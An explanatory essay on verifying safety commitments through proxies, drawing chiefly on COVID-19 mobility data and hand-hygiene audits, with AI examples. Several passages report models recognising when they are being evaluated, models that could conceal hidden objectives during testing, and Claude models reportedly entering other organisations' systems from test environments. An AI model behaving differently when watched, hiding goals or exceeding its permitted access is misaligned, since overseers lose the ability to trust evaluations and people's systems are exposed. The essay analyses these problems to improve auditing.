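# Measurable proxies and target behaviours in verifying compliance with safety commitments

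## How a safety commitment is turned into something measurable

A safety commitment is a promise, voluntary or legally required, to behave in a way that keeps a risk low. During the COVID-19 epidemic, governments asked whole populations to commit to staying apart from other people. Companies that build artificial intelligence now make such promises about what their systems will and will not do. It is hard to check whether these commitments are kept, because most of the relevant conduct happens where no verifier can watch it. Verifiers therefore measure something easier to observe and use it to infer the conduct.

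The target behaviour of a safety commitment is the conduct that the commitment exists to secure, whether or not anyone can observe it directly. If people promise to stay two metres away from anyone outside their household, the target behaviour is keeping that distance. A proxy is a quantity that a verifier measures instead because it is easier to observe, such as the number of passengers who board buses. *Novel approaches to estimate compliance with lockdown measures in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sheikh, Sheikh and Sheikh, 2020) lists public transport use as a possible measure, along with phone locations and road congestion, and gives the aim of a lockdown as less physical contact. Bus boardings are related to contact, since people who stay at home board no buses and a half-empty bus leaves room to spread out, but boarding data do not record how far apart people are.

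Validity is the degree to which a proxy reading supports the conclusion drawn from it about the target behaviour. It depends on the conclusion as much as on the number: one and the same passenger count can be good evidence that travel fell by half and poor evidence that the remaining passengers sat two metres apart. Coverage is the share of the relevant people, events or system runs that the measurement captures. A count that leaves out half the bus companies has poor coverage even if every boarding in it is correct. Substitution is the error of treating a good proxy reading as if it were the target behaviour, which a minister would commit by announcing, on the strength of quiet buses, that the public was keeping its distance. An audit is an examination by a party independent of the one under examination, and it ends in a stated conclusion about compliance. (Usage varies. The glossary that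 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provide also counts reviews that an organisation carries out on itself.)

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or code, and most models have learned to do this from data. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a model, that pursues goals with little or no human oversight by using tools, creating files and acting on the web. A developer is a company that trains models, not one that only uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, and a frontier developer is a company that produces such systems. Agents are much harder to check than chatbots, because a chatbot's conduct is mostly its text, while an agent may take thousands of actions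 on machines that belong to other people.

### From the promise to the verdict

There are seven steps from a safety commitment to its consequences: the promise in words, a precise statement of the behaviour, the choice of a proxy, the collection of data, the inference from data to behaviour, the verdict, and the consequences for the party judged. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory for the middle steps, using a four-level scheme from social science: a loose concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Keeping these levels apart separates two disagreements that people often have at once, one over whether the definition captures what they meant and another over whether the instrument captures the definition. The second requires more technical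 knowledge than the first, which anyone with a stake can join.

The first step is to check the commitment's wording, which may be too vague for anyone to break, as with "keep your distance". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises dating from 2023, and their totals ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. Twelve of the 16 earned credit for the loosely worded "advance AI safety research", but only five did for reporting safety evaluations. The gap may partly reflect how difficult the tasks are, but it is also easier to count as having advanced research than as having published a particular document.

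A precise definition of the behaviour has to settle what the wording of the commitment left open. A rule to stay two metres apart, for example, doesn't specify from whom, for how long, or whether a cashier behind glass counts. AI commitments have the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 under which models should not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", so somebody must decide whose intentions matter. The danger at this step is that the people writing the definition will leave out, without saying so, whatever part of the promise is hardest to measure.

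The next step is to choose a proxy, which may miss part of the behaviour or change for unrelated reasons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. For example, bus boardings don't capture parties in private houses, and they drop on a bank holiday because fewer buses run, not because people have become more careful.

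Data collection can fail by leaving out cases that differ from the ones it captures. The Department for Transport's *Domestic transport use by mode* explains that Britain counted bus passengers using card taps in London and ticket-machine records from around half of services elsewhere. For part of spring 2020, London passengers boarded by the middle doors without tapping, so *Quarterly bus statistics* has no London figures from mid-April to early June, during the first lockdown, when a verifier would most have wanted them. Even for the rest of the series, Transport for London's *Coronavirus publications* describes the taps as indications of travel, not an absolute measure of passenger numbers.

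Substitution happens during inference, when the verifier skips the premises that would connect the measurement to the behaviour. Inferring "people kept two metres apart" from "boardings fell by 80%" requires assuming that those who stopped riding did not meet elsewhere, and that those who still rode spread themselves out. Both assumptions may be true, but neither is in the data. Evidence for them in one city or month may not hold in another, which is why Wallach and colleagues want validity examined again in each context.

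A compliance verdict is either "complied" or "did not comply", so it can sound much more certain than the evidence justifies. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support inferring the claim from it. They point out that a fragile claim may still be true.

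The last step is to attach consequences to the measure. These can fall on people who broke no promise, or can lead the party being judged to improve the proxy and neglect the behaviour. Penalties for bus travel during the pandemic would have punished people who broke no promise, because taking a bus does not in itself break a promise to keep two metres away from others. The University of Leeds' *Public transport has been an essential service* reports that many passengers had no alternative. Among train users the share ranged from 41% in Aberdeen to nearly 70% in London, and bus users were slightly more likely to depend on the service.

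### Five kinds of proxy

It helps to sort proxies by what they record, because proxies of one kind tend to fail in similar ways.

| What the proxy records | Example outside AI | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as money, materials or computing power | Soap and hand rub that a hospital uses | Computing power that goes into training a model |
| Location and movement | Bus boardings, phone locations | The place where advanced AI chips are |
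| Procedures followed | Installing required equipment on an oil tanker | Publishing a safety policy |
| Behaviour under test | Hand cleaning while an observer watches | A model's actions in a staged evaluation |
| Outcomes | Infections that patients catch in hospital | Break-ins to outside systems by AI agents |

Medicine has a much older classification of this kind. *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* recounts that Donabedian proposed in 1966 to judge care by its structure (staff, training, facilities), its process (what providers do to and for the patient) and its outcomes. Donabedian expected good structure to promote good process, and good process to promote good outcomes. Anyone who infers safety from an input or a procedure makes a similar assumption, usually without having tested it.

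Hand hygiene is a useful case because hospitals have measured the same behaviour in several of these ways. *Effectiveness and Limitations of Hand Hygiene Promotion on Decreasing Healthcare–Associated Infections* used an input, the volume of soap and hand rub per 1,000 patient-days, as a surrogate. This measure covers nights and weekends but doesn't show whether anyone cleaned their hands at the moments that mattered. An observer with a checklist can see those moments, but staff behave differently with an observer in the room. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of a São Paulo intensive care unit by Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), human observers recorded compliance on 64.7% of occasions. Sensors running without an observer present recorded 40.3%, over about 26,000 occasions. Most of the gap probably comes from the staff's behaviour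 rather than from sensors missing hand cleaning, because when sensors and observers monitored together, the sensors recorded higher compliance than the observers did, at 70.6%.

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found the same pattern in Germany with dispensers that log each use over Wi-Fi. Adherence was 70% under observation and, by their estimate, 53% without it, and hand cleaning dropped back as soon as the observer left. The 53% is rough because it is based on a 24% fall in dispenser use, while the averages in the paper, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, differ by a third, which would put adherence nearer 47%. On either estimate, the observed rate overstated routine adherence by 17 percentage points or more. AI testing has a similar problem with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that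 it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The other AI examples also have weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues decline to define frontier AI by computing power or research spending, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) adds that implementation can be mixed. Outcomes are closest to the harm itself, but an outcome record needs both a count of harms or violations and the amount of activity behind it. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. Four cases in a thousand runs would warrant a very different judgement from four in a hundred million.

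### Why verifiers use proxies at all

Verifiers mostly have little choice but to use proxies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* describes direct observation as needing many observers and a great deal of time to see a small percentage of the occasions for hand hygiene, and Casaroto and colleagues cite a study in which the share was 1.3%. Direct observation is also slow to produce results. During the epidemic, the Department for Transport could publish daily road traffic figures only by checking them less thoroughly than its usual statistics.

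Privacy and secrecy rule out some otherwise feasible measurements. Sheikh and colleagues write that Austria, Germany and Italy used anonymous, aggregated phone data to track distancing, while China, South Korea and Taiwan used data on individuals, which are more informative but also more intrusive. With AI companies, the obstacle is confidentiality, some of which is legitimate because details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information and having them publish their conclusions.

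Rare harms pose a different difficulty, because a verifier who relies on recorded outcomes has to wait for the harm to occur. If an agent causes a serious accident once in 100,000 runs, a verifier who watches 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of seeing none.

An imperfect proxy can be very useful under these conditions. The German dispensers could not detect when hands needed cleaning, but their data still revealed the flaw in a method that could. Britain's road traffic series, based on about 275 counting sites, is suitable for tracking changes in traffic but not for measuring its volume. That is enough for an official who only needs to know whether traffic went up.

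Some proxies are also much more informative in one direction. A packed bus is almost proof that its passengers are not two metres apart, but an empty bus is very little evidence of where people went instead. Seth and Sankarapu find a similar asymmetry in AI testing. Behavioural tests can establish that a model has a capability, but they cannot establish that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one.

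### Step, behaviour and harm

Asking whether a party complied can mean asking at least three things: whether it took the promised step, whether the target behaviour occurred, and whether that behaviour reduced the harm.

One set of international rules for oil tankers required both a step and a behaviour. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared a provision that made tanker owners install specified equipment with one that made operators limit the oil they discharged at sea. Owners and operators had strong economic reasons to cheat on both provisions, which applied to the same countries over the same years. Compliance with the equipment rule was much higher. An inspector who finds the equipment on board knows that the owner took the step, but not how much oil the crew discharges. Finding out how much cleaner the sea became requires measurements of the sea.

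A commitment can be broken and still prevent harm, or kept and prevent little. People who promise to stay two metres apart but manage only one and a half may still prevent many infections, while people who stay exactly two metres apart for hours in an unventilated room may prevent few. For an AI developer, the step might be a published policy against unauthorised access, the behaviour an agent staying out of systems it has no permission to enter, and the harm the damage that intrusions cause. The law may cover only the step. Seth and Sankarapu observe that a provider can satisfy the letter of a statute with documents and self-attestation while outsiders still have no good way to check the underlying claim.

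## Phone and transit records as a measure of distancing

During the lockdowns of 2020, governments and epidemiologists judged distancing mainly from phone movements and transport use. Researchers later compared these proxies with surveys of whom people had met and with estimates of how often two phones came within six feet of each other. The proxies matched these measures well in the first weeks of the epidemic and much less well afterwards.

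### From a phone's position to a percentage

Location data come mainly from mobile operators, which know which mast each phone is near, and from apps, which can report a phone's GPS coordinates with the user's permission. An analyst then needs a rule for when a change of position counts as a trip. Jeffrey, Walters and colleagues (2020) used both sources in *Anonymised and aggregated crowd level mobility data from mobile phones*, a report from Imperial College London. In the data from the operator O2, a trip was a move from one cluster of antenna areas to another, where the phone then stayed long enough to look stationary. In the data from Facebook's app, a trip was a move between map squares of about 25 square kilometres from one location update to the next. Facebook's rule would therefore usually miss a short walk to a friend's birthday party.

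Other companies count visits to places. Google's Community Mobility Reports sort visits into groceries and pharmacies, other shops and recreation, workplaces, transit stations and parks, and separately report time at home. The sorting is hard to check. In *Estimating social contact rates for the COVID-19 pandemic using Google mobility* (2023), Prestige, Coletti and colleagues could not find a clear account of how Google assigns a visit to a category. Google compares each day's figure with a baseline, the median for the same weekday between 3 January and 6 February 2020 (Jewell, Futoma and colleagues, *It's complicated*, 2021). If a district's workplaces had a median of 1,000 Monday visits in that period and 400 visits on a Monday in April, the published figure is −60%.

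The choice of baseline affects how large the drop in movement appears. Britain's transport figures used the first week of February, but Jeffrey and colleagues used 10–16 March, the first week of their Facebook data. By then the epidemic was already changing behaviour. The government had asked people with symptoms to isolate on 12 March, and on 16 March it asked everyone to stop non-essential contact and travel. If trips that week were already 10% below normal, a reading of 37% of the baseline would be 33% of normal, and people would have cut their movements by more than the published figure.

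### From a percentage to a claim about compliance

Jeffrey and colleagues found that Facebook users' trips fell from around 99% of the baseline on 18 March 2020 to around 37% on 26 March. The steepest drop came on 24 March, the day after the prime minister announced the lockdown. They concluded in the full title of their report that "initial compliance with COVID-19 social distancing interventions was high", and kept that wording in the journal version of July 2020.

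They were more careful in the text, writing only that journeys "may be a good proxy for non-household social interactions" and that handset movements may not always capture changes in contact. They were somewhat reassured that the Facebook and O2 series agreed. That agreement is good evidence that trips fell, but both series count trips, so they could match perfectly and still be wrong about meetings.

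They also concluded that adherence was waning, because trips rose by 0.15 percentage points a day from 27 March to 20 April and by 0.51 points a day from 27 April until their data ended on 22 May. But the government encouraged people in England who could not work from home to return to work on 11 May, and from 13 May it allowed several outings a day for exercise or to visit parks. People could therefore make more trips, and raise the index, without breaking a rule. The relaxation cannot account for the whole rise, which had sped up two weeks earlier. Still, a count of trips cannot separate people who had tired of the old rules from people who were following the new ones.

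British officials drew similar conclusions on television. The Royal Statistical Society's *Transport statistics* says transport data were suddenly in demand as a proxy for adherence, and travel figures became a key feature of the government's press briefings. At the briefing of 1 April 2020, Yvonne Doyle, medical director of Public Health England, took a one-day rise of around 10% in car use as a sign that some people were not sticking to the rules, according to ITV News' *'Concerning' spike in motor vehicle usage prompts warning for public* (2020). ITV dated the rise from 29 March, a Sunday, so part of it may have been key workers driving to work on the Monday.

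After Easter, Stephen Powis, the medical director of NHS England, pointed to reduced traffic and public transport use and said that "compliance levels are very high". According to CIHT's *Medical director praises Easter travel compliance*, the figure behind this remark was for Easter Monday, when motor vehicle journeys fell below 30% of their February level. But Easter Monday is a public holiday, and officials explained in a note to the UK government's *COVID-19 Press Conference Slides* (2020) for 24 April that they had adjusted the Tube and bus figures for Easter, but not those for road traffic and national rail. The same slides put traffic at 59% below the first week of February and rail and Tube use at more than 95% below. Anyone calculating a compliance rate from these data would first have to choose between two very different figures.

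Humpherson (2020), the director general of the UK's statistics regulator, invited the Department for Transport to state that the regulator regarded the figures as consistent with its code of practice. This endorsement did not extend to the inference that speakers drew from them.

The government also had evidence closer to the target behaviour. *Social distancing rules respected* (Moran, 2020) reports survey results for 3–13 April in which 97% of adults said they had avoided contact with people from outside their household, and 85% said they had stayed in or gone out only for permitted reasons. People may well overstate their compliance when a survey asks whether they have obeyed the law. Taken at face value, though, the results imply that at least 12% of adults had gone out for reasons that were not permitted but had still avoided contact with others, so staying at home and staying apart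 were commitments that people could keep or break separately.

### What trip counts leave out

Flowminder's *Data considerations* gives a reason to doubt any compliance rate based on phone records alone. Flowminder is an organisation that helps governments and researchers use mobile operators' data. Lockdown rules exempt key workers, people returning home, people supporting their families and people who need health care, among others. Phone records don't include the reason for a journey, so an analyst cannot tell how many journeys were exempt and how many broke the rules.

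Suppose that trips in two towns have both fallen to 40% of normal. The first town has a large hospital and a food warehouse, and 35 of every 40 remaining trips are exempt. In the second town, only 10 of every 40 are. Relative to normal traffic, the second town has six times as many forbidden trips as the first, even though both have the same index. The index does give an upper limit on forbidden trips. On the first weekend after the lockdown began, trips in the Facebook data were at about 15% of the baseline, so forbidden trips cannot have exceeded about 15% of the baseline, at least among journeys long enough to register.

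Exempt trips make compliance look lower than it is, but visits to other people's homes make it look higher. A host who has ten friends to dinner makes no trip. The friends' visit falls outside Google's categories of shops, workplaces, stations and parks, and if they live nearby, it may not register as a trip in Facebook's data either. Both datasets could therefore suggest high compliance on an evening when many households were breaking the rules.

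Phone movements, like bus boardings, also do not measure how far apart people stay once they are out. Grantz, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mobile phone data to inform analysis of COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that aggregate records cannot distinguish an unprotected ride on public transport from a journey in one's own car. The virus spreads over a few metres, but the records count movements between areas that are usually at least 500 square metres. The records also follow a device and not its owner. Some operators record a phone's location only when its owner makes a call or sends a text, so a person who stays at home as the rules require and switches to internet calls can drop out of the data.

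### Whose phones the data cover

Many American studies used data from SafeGraph, a company that gathered locations from about 47 million devices through apps and published hourly visit counts for more than six million places. SafeGraph compared its sample with the census and described the data as well sampled across demographic categories. But it had to guess each owner's characteristics from the neighbourhood where the phone was at night, and it compared only national totals.

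Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested SafeGraph's data against an independent count of visitors to polling places on election day. They defined coverage at a place as C = S/T, where S is the number of visits SafeGraph recorded and T is the true number. T is normally unknown, but American voter files show who voted in person on election day, along with each voter's age and recorded or estimated race, and precinct lists show where they voted. For North Carolina's 2018 general election, Coston and colleagues matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places. Polling places such as fire stations and church halls also have visitors who aren't there to vote, so the study subtracted the average of SafeGraph's counts for the day before and the day after from its election-day count.

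SafeGraph's counts rose sharply on election day, so the data registered the crowds. The counts were much worse at showing which polling places were busy. The rank correlation between recorded and true turnout was only 0.383, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Places where SafeGraph recorded 20 extra devices had between about 300 and 2,300 voters.

Coverage was also lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). These correlations are weak and might have come from the kinds of buildings where different groups vote. Coston and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, and neither correlation was as negative on any of those days as on election day.

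Weak correlations of this kind can still misdirect a lot of resources. If officials had handed out masks in proportion to recorded visits, the polling places with the oldest and least white voters would have received 13% of the masks when their turnout warranted 21%, a shortfall of 37%. The places with the youngest and whitest voters would have received 33% more than their share. The finding applies to places, not individuals, because SafeGraph's data are not broken down by visitor.

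How much low coverage distorts a claim about compliance depends on how the analyst uses the data. Low coverage does not affect the percentage change at a single place as long as it stays constant, because the same fraction applies to both days and cancels out. The fraction does not cancel when the analyst combines groups that behaved differently and were covered at different rates. If older people stayed in more than younger people did, an index that draws mostly on younger people's phones will understate how much the whole population cut its outings.

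### Visits compared with contacts

Even a complete count of outings would not show how many people met. Prestige and colleagues examined the connection between the two using CoMix, a survey that asked people how many others they had met the previous day. The British survey began on 23 March 2020 with a panel of 1,500 adults, later 2,500, and the study used 121,057 completed questionnaires. They compared contacts at work with Google's workplace visits, and contacts in other settings, such as shops and buses, with the average of Google's figures for shops and recreation, groceries and pharmacies, and transit stations. They left out contacts at home, partly because Google measures time at home rather than visits, so guests are missing from this comparison too.

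There are two simple ways to turn visits into contacts, and they rest on different ideas of how people meet. Let m be the number of visits as a fraction of the baseline, and c₀ the average number of contacts before the pandemic. If people meet by arrangement, as on a date, each outing brings the same number of contacts as before, and contacts fall in line with visits:

c = c₀m

If people meet by chance, as on a train, there are fewer passengers and each of them also finds fewer others on board. Contacts then fall with the square of visits:

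c = c₀m²

If visits halve, contacts therefore fall to 50% of their former level under the first formula and 25% under the second. Before the pandemic, British people averaged 3.48 contacts a day outside home, work and school, so the same Google reading could mean 1.74 contacts or 0.87. Real outings mix the two kinds of meeting, since a commuter sits among strangers on the train and then meets colleagues.

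The other two models are a straight-line regression and a curved one, which Prestige and colleagues fitted to the British CoMix answers from March 2020 to March 2021. They then used all four models to scale down a table of pre-pandemic contacts between age groups, and converted each result into a partial reproduction number, which is roughly the number of people one infected person would infect through one kind of contact, such as contact at work. They also calculated this number from the contacts reported to CoMix, and measured the typical gap between the modelled and survey-based numbers (the root mean squared error).

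| Country | Kind of contact | Error with visits used directly (c = c₀m) | Error with the best regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Work | 0.203 | 0.063 |
| UK | Other | 0.307 | 0.026 |
| Belgium | Work | 0.283 | 0.113 |
| Belgium | Other | 0.552 | 0.096 |
| Netherlands | Work | 0.595 | 0.270 |
| Netherlands | Other | 0.693 | 0.121 |

The model that used visits directly had the largest error of the four in every case, and the model that used squared visits had the second largest. The regressions had an unfair advantage in the UK because they were fitted to UK data, but even in Belgium and the Netherlands the better one cut the error by more than half. The two simpler models also predicted more contacts than the regressions did. British people had apparently reduced their contacts by more than their visits, so a verifier who treated Google's percentages as a direct measure of compliance would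 have underestimated it.

A correction that works in one year may not work in the next. In the second year of the British survey, people reported fewer contacts for a given number of visits than they had in the first, and all four models became less accurate. Over the longer period, the best model for work contacts, now the straight line, had an error of 0.290. (The paper gives an error of 5.367 for other contacts when visits are used directly. This is probably a mistake, because it is larger than the reproduction number at the start of the epidemic, which most estimates put at around 3.) Prestige and colleagues could not tell whether survey participants had changed their behaviour, the relation between visits and contacts had changed, or the survey had recruited different people. In Belgium, the error for work contacts rose only from 0.113 to 0.114, although CoMix did not run there for part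 of 2020 and mostly ran while restrictions were in force.

### Six feet in Connecticut

CoMix depends on people's memory and honesty. Crawford, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of close interpersonal contact on COVID-19 incidence*, instead estimated contact from phone location records in Connecticut from February 2020 to January 2021. Each record included a position and an estimate of its error, so they treated the position as a range of possible locations rather than a point. When two phones were stationary near each other at the same time, the researchers calculated the probability that the phones were within six feet of each other, the distance in official American guidance. They then added up the probabilities for each town and day, so a pair with a probability of 0.3 contributed 0.3 of a contact.

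The sample contained 788,842 devices between May 2020 and January 2021, equal to about 22% of the state's residents, but only 141,617, or about 4%, on an average day. A contact enters the data only if both phones are in the sample. If phones entered the sample independently, the data would include roughly one in 600 of the contacts on a given day. The measure can track changes in contact but not the total number of contacts.

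Connecticut began to reopen on 20 May 2020, and by the beginning of July most of the movement measures from Google, Apple, Facebook and other companies had returned to about their February and March levels. But close contact stayed low and rose only slowly from June to August, months in which the state also had few infections. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people had gone back to work, shops and recreation while keeping their distance. Part of the recovery in movement may have been seasonal, since the baselines came from winter. Under either explanation, an official who judged distancing by movement would have wrongly concluded that the public had given it up.

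The contact measure was also informative about single towns. Contact in Danbury was high from July, and between 2 and 20 August the town reported at least 178 new cases, up from 40 in the week before. A statewide epidemic model fitted the course of infections better with the contact measure than with any of the movement measures Crawford and colleagues tried.

An estimate of six-foot contact is itself a proxy. Crawford and colleagues excluded contact at people's homes, so the measure misses transmission within households and may miss contact with many guests. It also misses most contact on buses and trains, because it counts only stationary phones, and it can count neighbours on different floors of a building as close together. Coverage was slightly lower in towns with more poor and non-white residents. Coston and colleagues also found lower coverage of non-white people in North Carolina.

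### How the link to infections changed

Most studies of movement data compared movement directly with infections, without measuring contact between people. Hamada Badr and colleagues did so for the 25 US counties with the most confirmed cases, using phone data from 1 January to 20 April 2020. According to Indiana CTSI's summary of the study, they found that reduced movement correlated strongly with slower growth in cases.

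Gatalo, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between phone mobility data and COVID-19 cases*, replied in a letter that the correlation between mobility and case growth did not last. They used three measures from the data company Unacast: distance travelled, visits to non-essential places, and the density of encounters between phones. The correlation with case growth was around 0.6 between 27 March and 20 April, but 0.11 or less for all three measures in the next two periods, which ended on 24 May and 22 July. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in case growth that a straight-line relation with mobility accounts for, which fell from about 36% to about 1%. According to *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña*, Badr's group later extended its analysis to September 2020 and found no linear association after April.

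Jewell and colleagues, who worked at Apple, used Google's data in a much larger study of 2,951 US counties from February 2020 to February 2021. They modelled the weekly growth of infections from movement, temperature, population and mask wearing, and let the effect of movement vary between metropolitan areas and between four 13-week periods. The model fitted best in the spring of 2020 and in counties with more than 250,000 people. Over the whole year, it accounted for 40% of the variation in growth in the Northeast but only 15% in the South. Movement had a strong effect around New York in the first two periods, around Green Bay, Wisconsin, in the last three, and around San Francisco in none. Jewell and colleagues concluded that movement was not a reliable leading indicator of infections.

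Two of their findings help explain why the early results were so good. In the spring of 2020 all the measures of movement changed together, so it hardly mattered which one a researcher chose, but between May and October they diverged. Americans also began wearing masks in the same weeks of April that they stopped travelling, so masks probably account for some of the effect that early studies attributed to reduced movement.

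A weaker link between movement and infections does not prove that movement became a worse measure of distancing, because masks can reduce infections among people who meet as often as before. Kishore, Taylor and colleagues, in *The relationship between human mobility measures and SAR-Cov-2 transmission*, found that the link weakened after the first 15 weeks in 1,396 US counties. One reason they give is that the reproduction number barely changed in the later weeks, which left little for any measure to predict. Movement can affect infections, but people also change their movements in response to rising cases, as *Revealing associations between spatial time series trends of COVID-19 incidence* points out. The studies by Prestige and Crawford are better evidence that movement became a less accurate proxy for distancing, since both compared movement with some measure of contact.

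### What movement data did well

Movement data had serious defenders in 2020, and they were largely right for the first wave. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cell phone location data can help monitor COVID-19 rates* (2020), the physician Shiv Sehra argued that anonymised phone locations could help officials predict the course of the epidemic. *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates* (Gao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used data from more than 45 million phones and found that Americans travelled shorter distances and spent more time at home, and that cases took longer to double after stay-at-home orders. Grantz and colleagues, despite their warnings, noted that collecting such data on a similar scale without phones would have been exceedingly difficult, and that perfect data are rarely available in an emergency.

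The data were also cheap for researchers and arrived quickly. Google's reports covered 131 countries by the spring of 2020, according to Sheikh and colleagues, and anyone could download them. Contact surveys were expensive, and only some countries ran them.

Surveys also tended to start late. CoMix began in the UK on the day the prime minister announced the lockdown, so it has no record of the week before, when trips had already begun to fall. Jeffrey and colleagues could date the decline because phones were already recording movements. Crawford and colleagues likewise found that contact in Connecticut fell about a week before the governor's order took effect. Without such records, researchers could easily attribute the whole change to the orders.

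The early readings were also easier to interpret because they were so extreme. When trips fall by about 60% in eight days, contacts outside the home have almost certainly fallen too, and only the size of that fall is in doubt. A reading of 95% of normal is much harder to interpret, because it is compatible with crowded bars and with a public that goes out but keeps apart. Jewell and colleagues similarly conclude from the infection data that almost any measure of movement would have worked during the steep drop, but that the choice needs much more care as movement gets back towards normal. For a country without its own contact survey, Prestige and colleagues recommend a regression fitted to another country's survey, or the square of visits if a simple formula is needed.

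## What a proxy reading allows one to infer

Trip counts were much better evidence about distancing in the spring of 2020 than in the summer. In general, the strength of a reading as evidence depends on how often the same reading would occur under the opposite behaviour. A verifier who can estimate that frequency can calculate how far to trust the reading.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 80% of the parties to a commitment comply, and that 95% of compliers and 30% of violators pass a check. Of 1,000 parties, 800 comply, and 760 of those pass. Of the 200 violators, 60 pass. So 820 parties pass, and 760 of them are compliers. A pass therefore raises the probability that a party complies from 80% to about 93%.

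This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If C stands for compliance and V for violation, and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) / [P(pass | C) × P(C) + P(pass | V) × P(V)]

P(pass | C), the 95% of compliers who pass, is easily confused with P(C | pass), the share of passing parties who comply. The two happen to be close in this example, but if only 20% of parties complied, the same check would produce 190 passes from compliers and 240 from violators, so a party that passed would probably be a violator.

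The contribution of the check itself is easier to see in odds. Before the check, the odds of compliance are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among compliers divided by the pass rate among violators:

L = P(pass | C) / P(pass | V) = 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 3.2

The new odds are about 12.7 to 1, which is again a probability of 93%. The likelihood ratio measures how much a pass changes the odds of compliance, whatever share of parties complied to begin with. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

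If violators learn to pass 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a pass leaves the probability of compliance at 81%. It would take more than 21 independent passes to provide as much evidence as one did before. The overall pass rate rises from 82% to 94%, so anyone watching it would think that compliance had improved. Failures also become less informative, because only 20 of the 60 parties that fail are violators, compared with 140 of 180 before.

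*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a series of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the attacks fail, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine. If the same attacks would also succeed against 85% of acceptably safe models, failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Testers usually report how often an attack succeeds, but that figure alone doesn't show how informative the test is.

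The pass rate among violators is the hard number to estimate, because doing so requires known violators. For AI models, testers can use a reference model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests flag them.

### Chains of correlation

Verifiers often have no data that connect the proxy to the target directly. They may have one study in which the proxy correlates with some intermediate quantity, and another in which that quantity correlates with the target, and conclude that the proxy must correlate with the target too. This does not follow. Let a be the correlation between the proxy and the intermediate quantity, b the correlation between the intermediate quantity and the target, and r the unknown correlation between the proxy and the target. The two known correlations only confine r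 to a range:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.6, r can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

A negative value is possible because the proxy and the target may correlate with different parts of the intermediate quantity. Suppose people make only two kinds of trip, bus rides to work and visits to friends, and the two vary equally from week to week. In weeks when people commute less, they tend to visit friends slightly more, so the correlation between rides and visits is −0.28. Each then has a correlation of exactly 0.6 with the total number of trips. An official who used bus rides to measure trips, and trips to measure visits, would tend to report progress in the weeks when people visited each other less.

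The table assumes that both links are equally strong and gives the lowest possible correlation between proxy and target. It also gives the product ab, which is the best guess when nothing else is known about the three quantities, according to *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Correlation at each link | Lowest possible correlation of proxy and target | Product of the two |
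|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

If a proxy has a positive correlation a with a third variable, and that variable has a positive correlation b with the target behaviour, the proxy and target are certain to correlate positively only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a and b are equal, each must exceed 0.707. Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009), in *The Transitivity Misconception of Pearson's Correlation Coefficient*, note that correlations this strong are very rare in fields such as education. In their example from real data, longer films had higher ratings (0.32) and newer films were longer (0.51), but newer films had lower ratings (−0.15). When they gave a problem of this kind to 279 statistics students in Madrid, 49% inferred a positive correlation that didn't necessarily follow.

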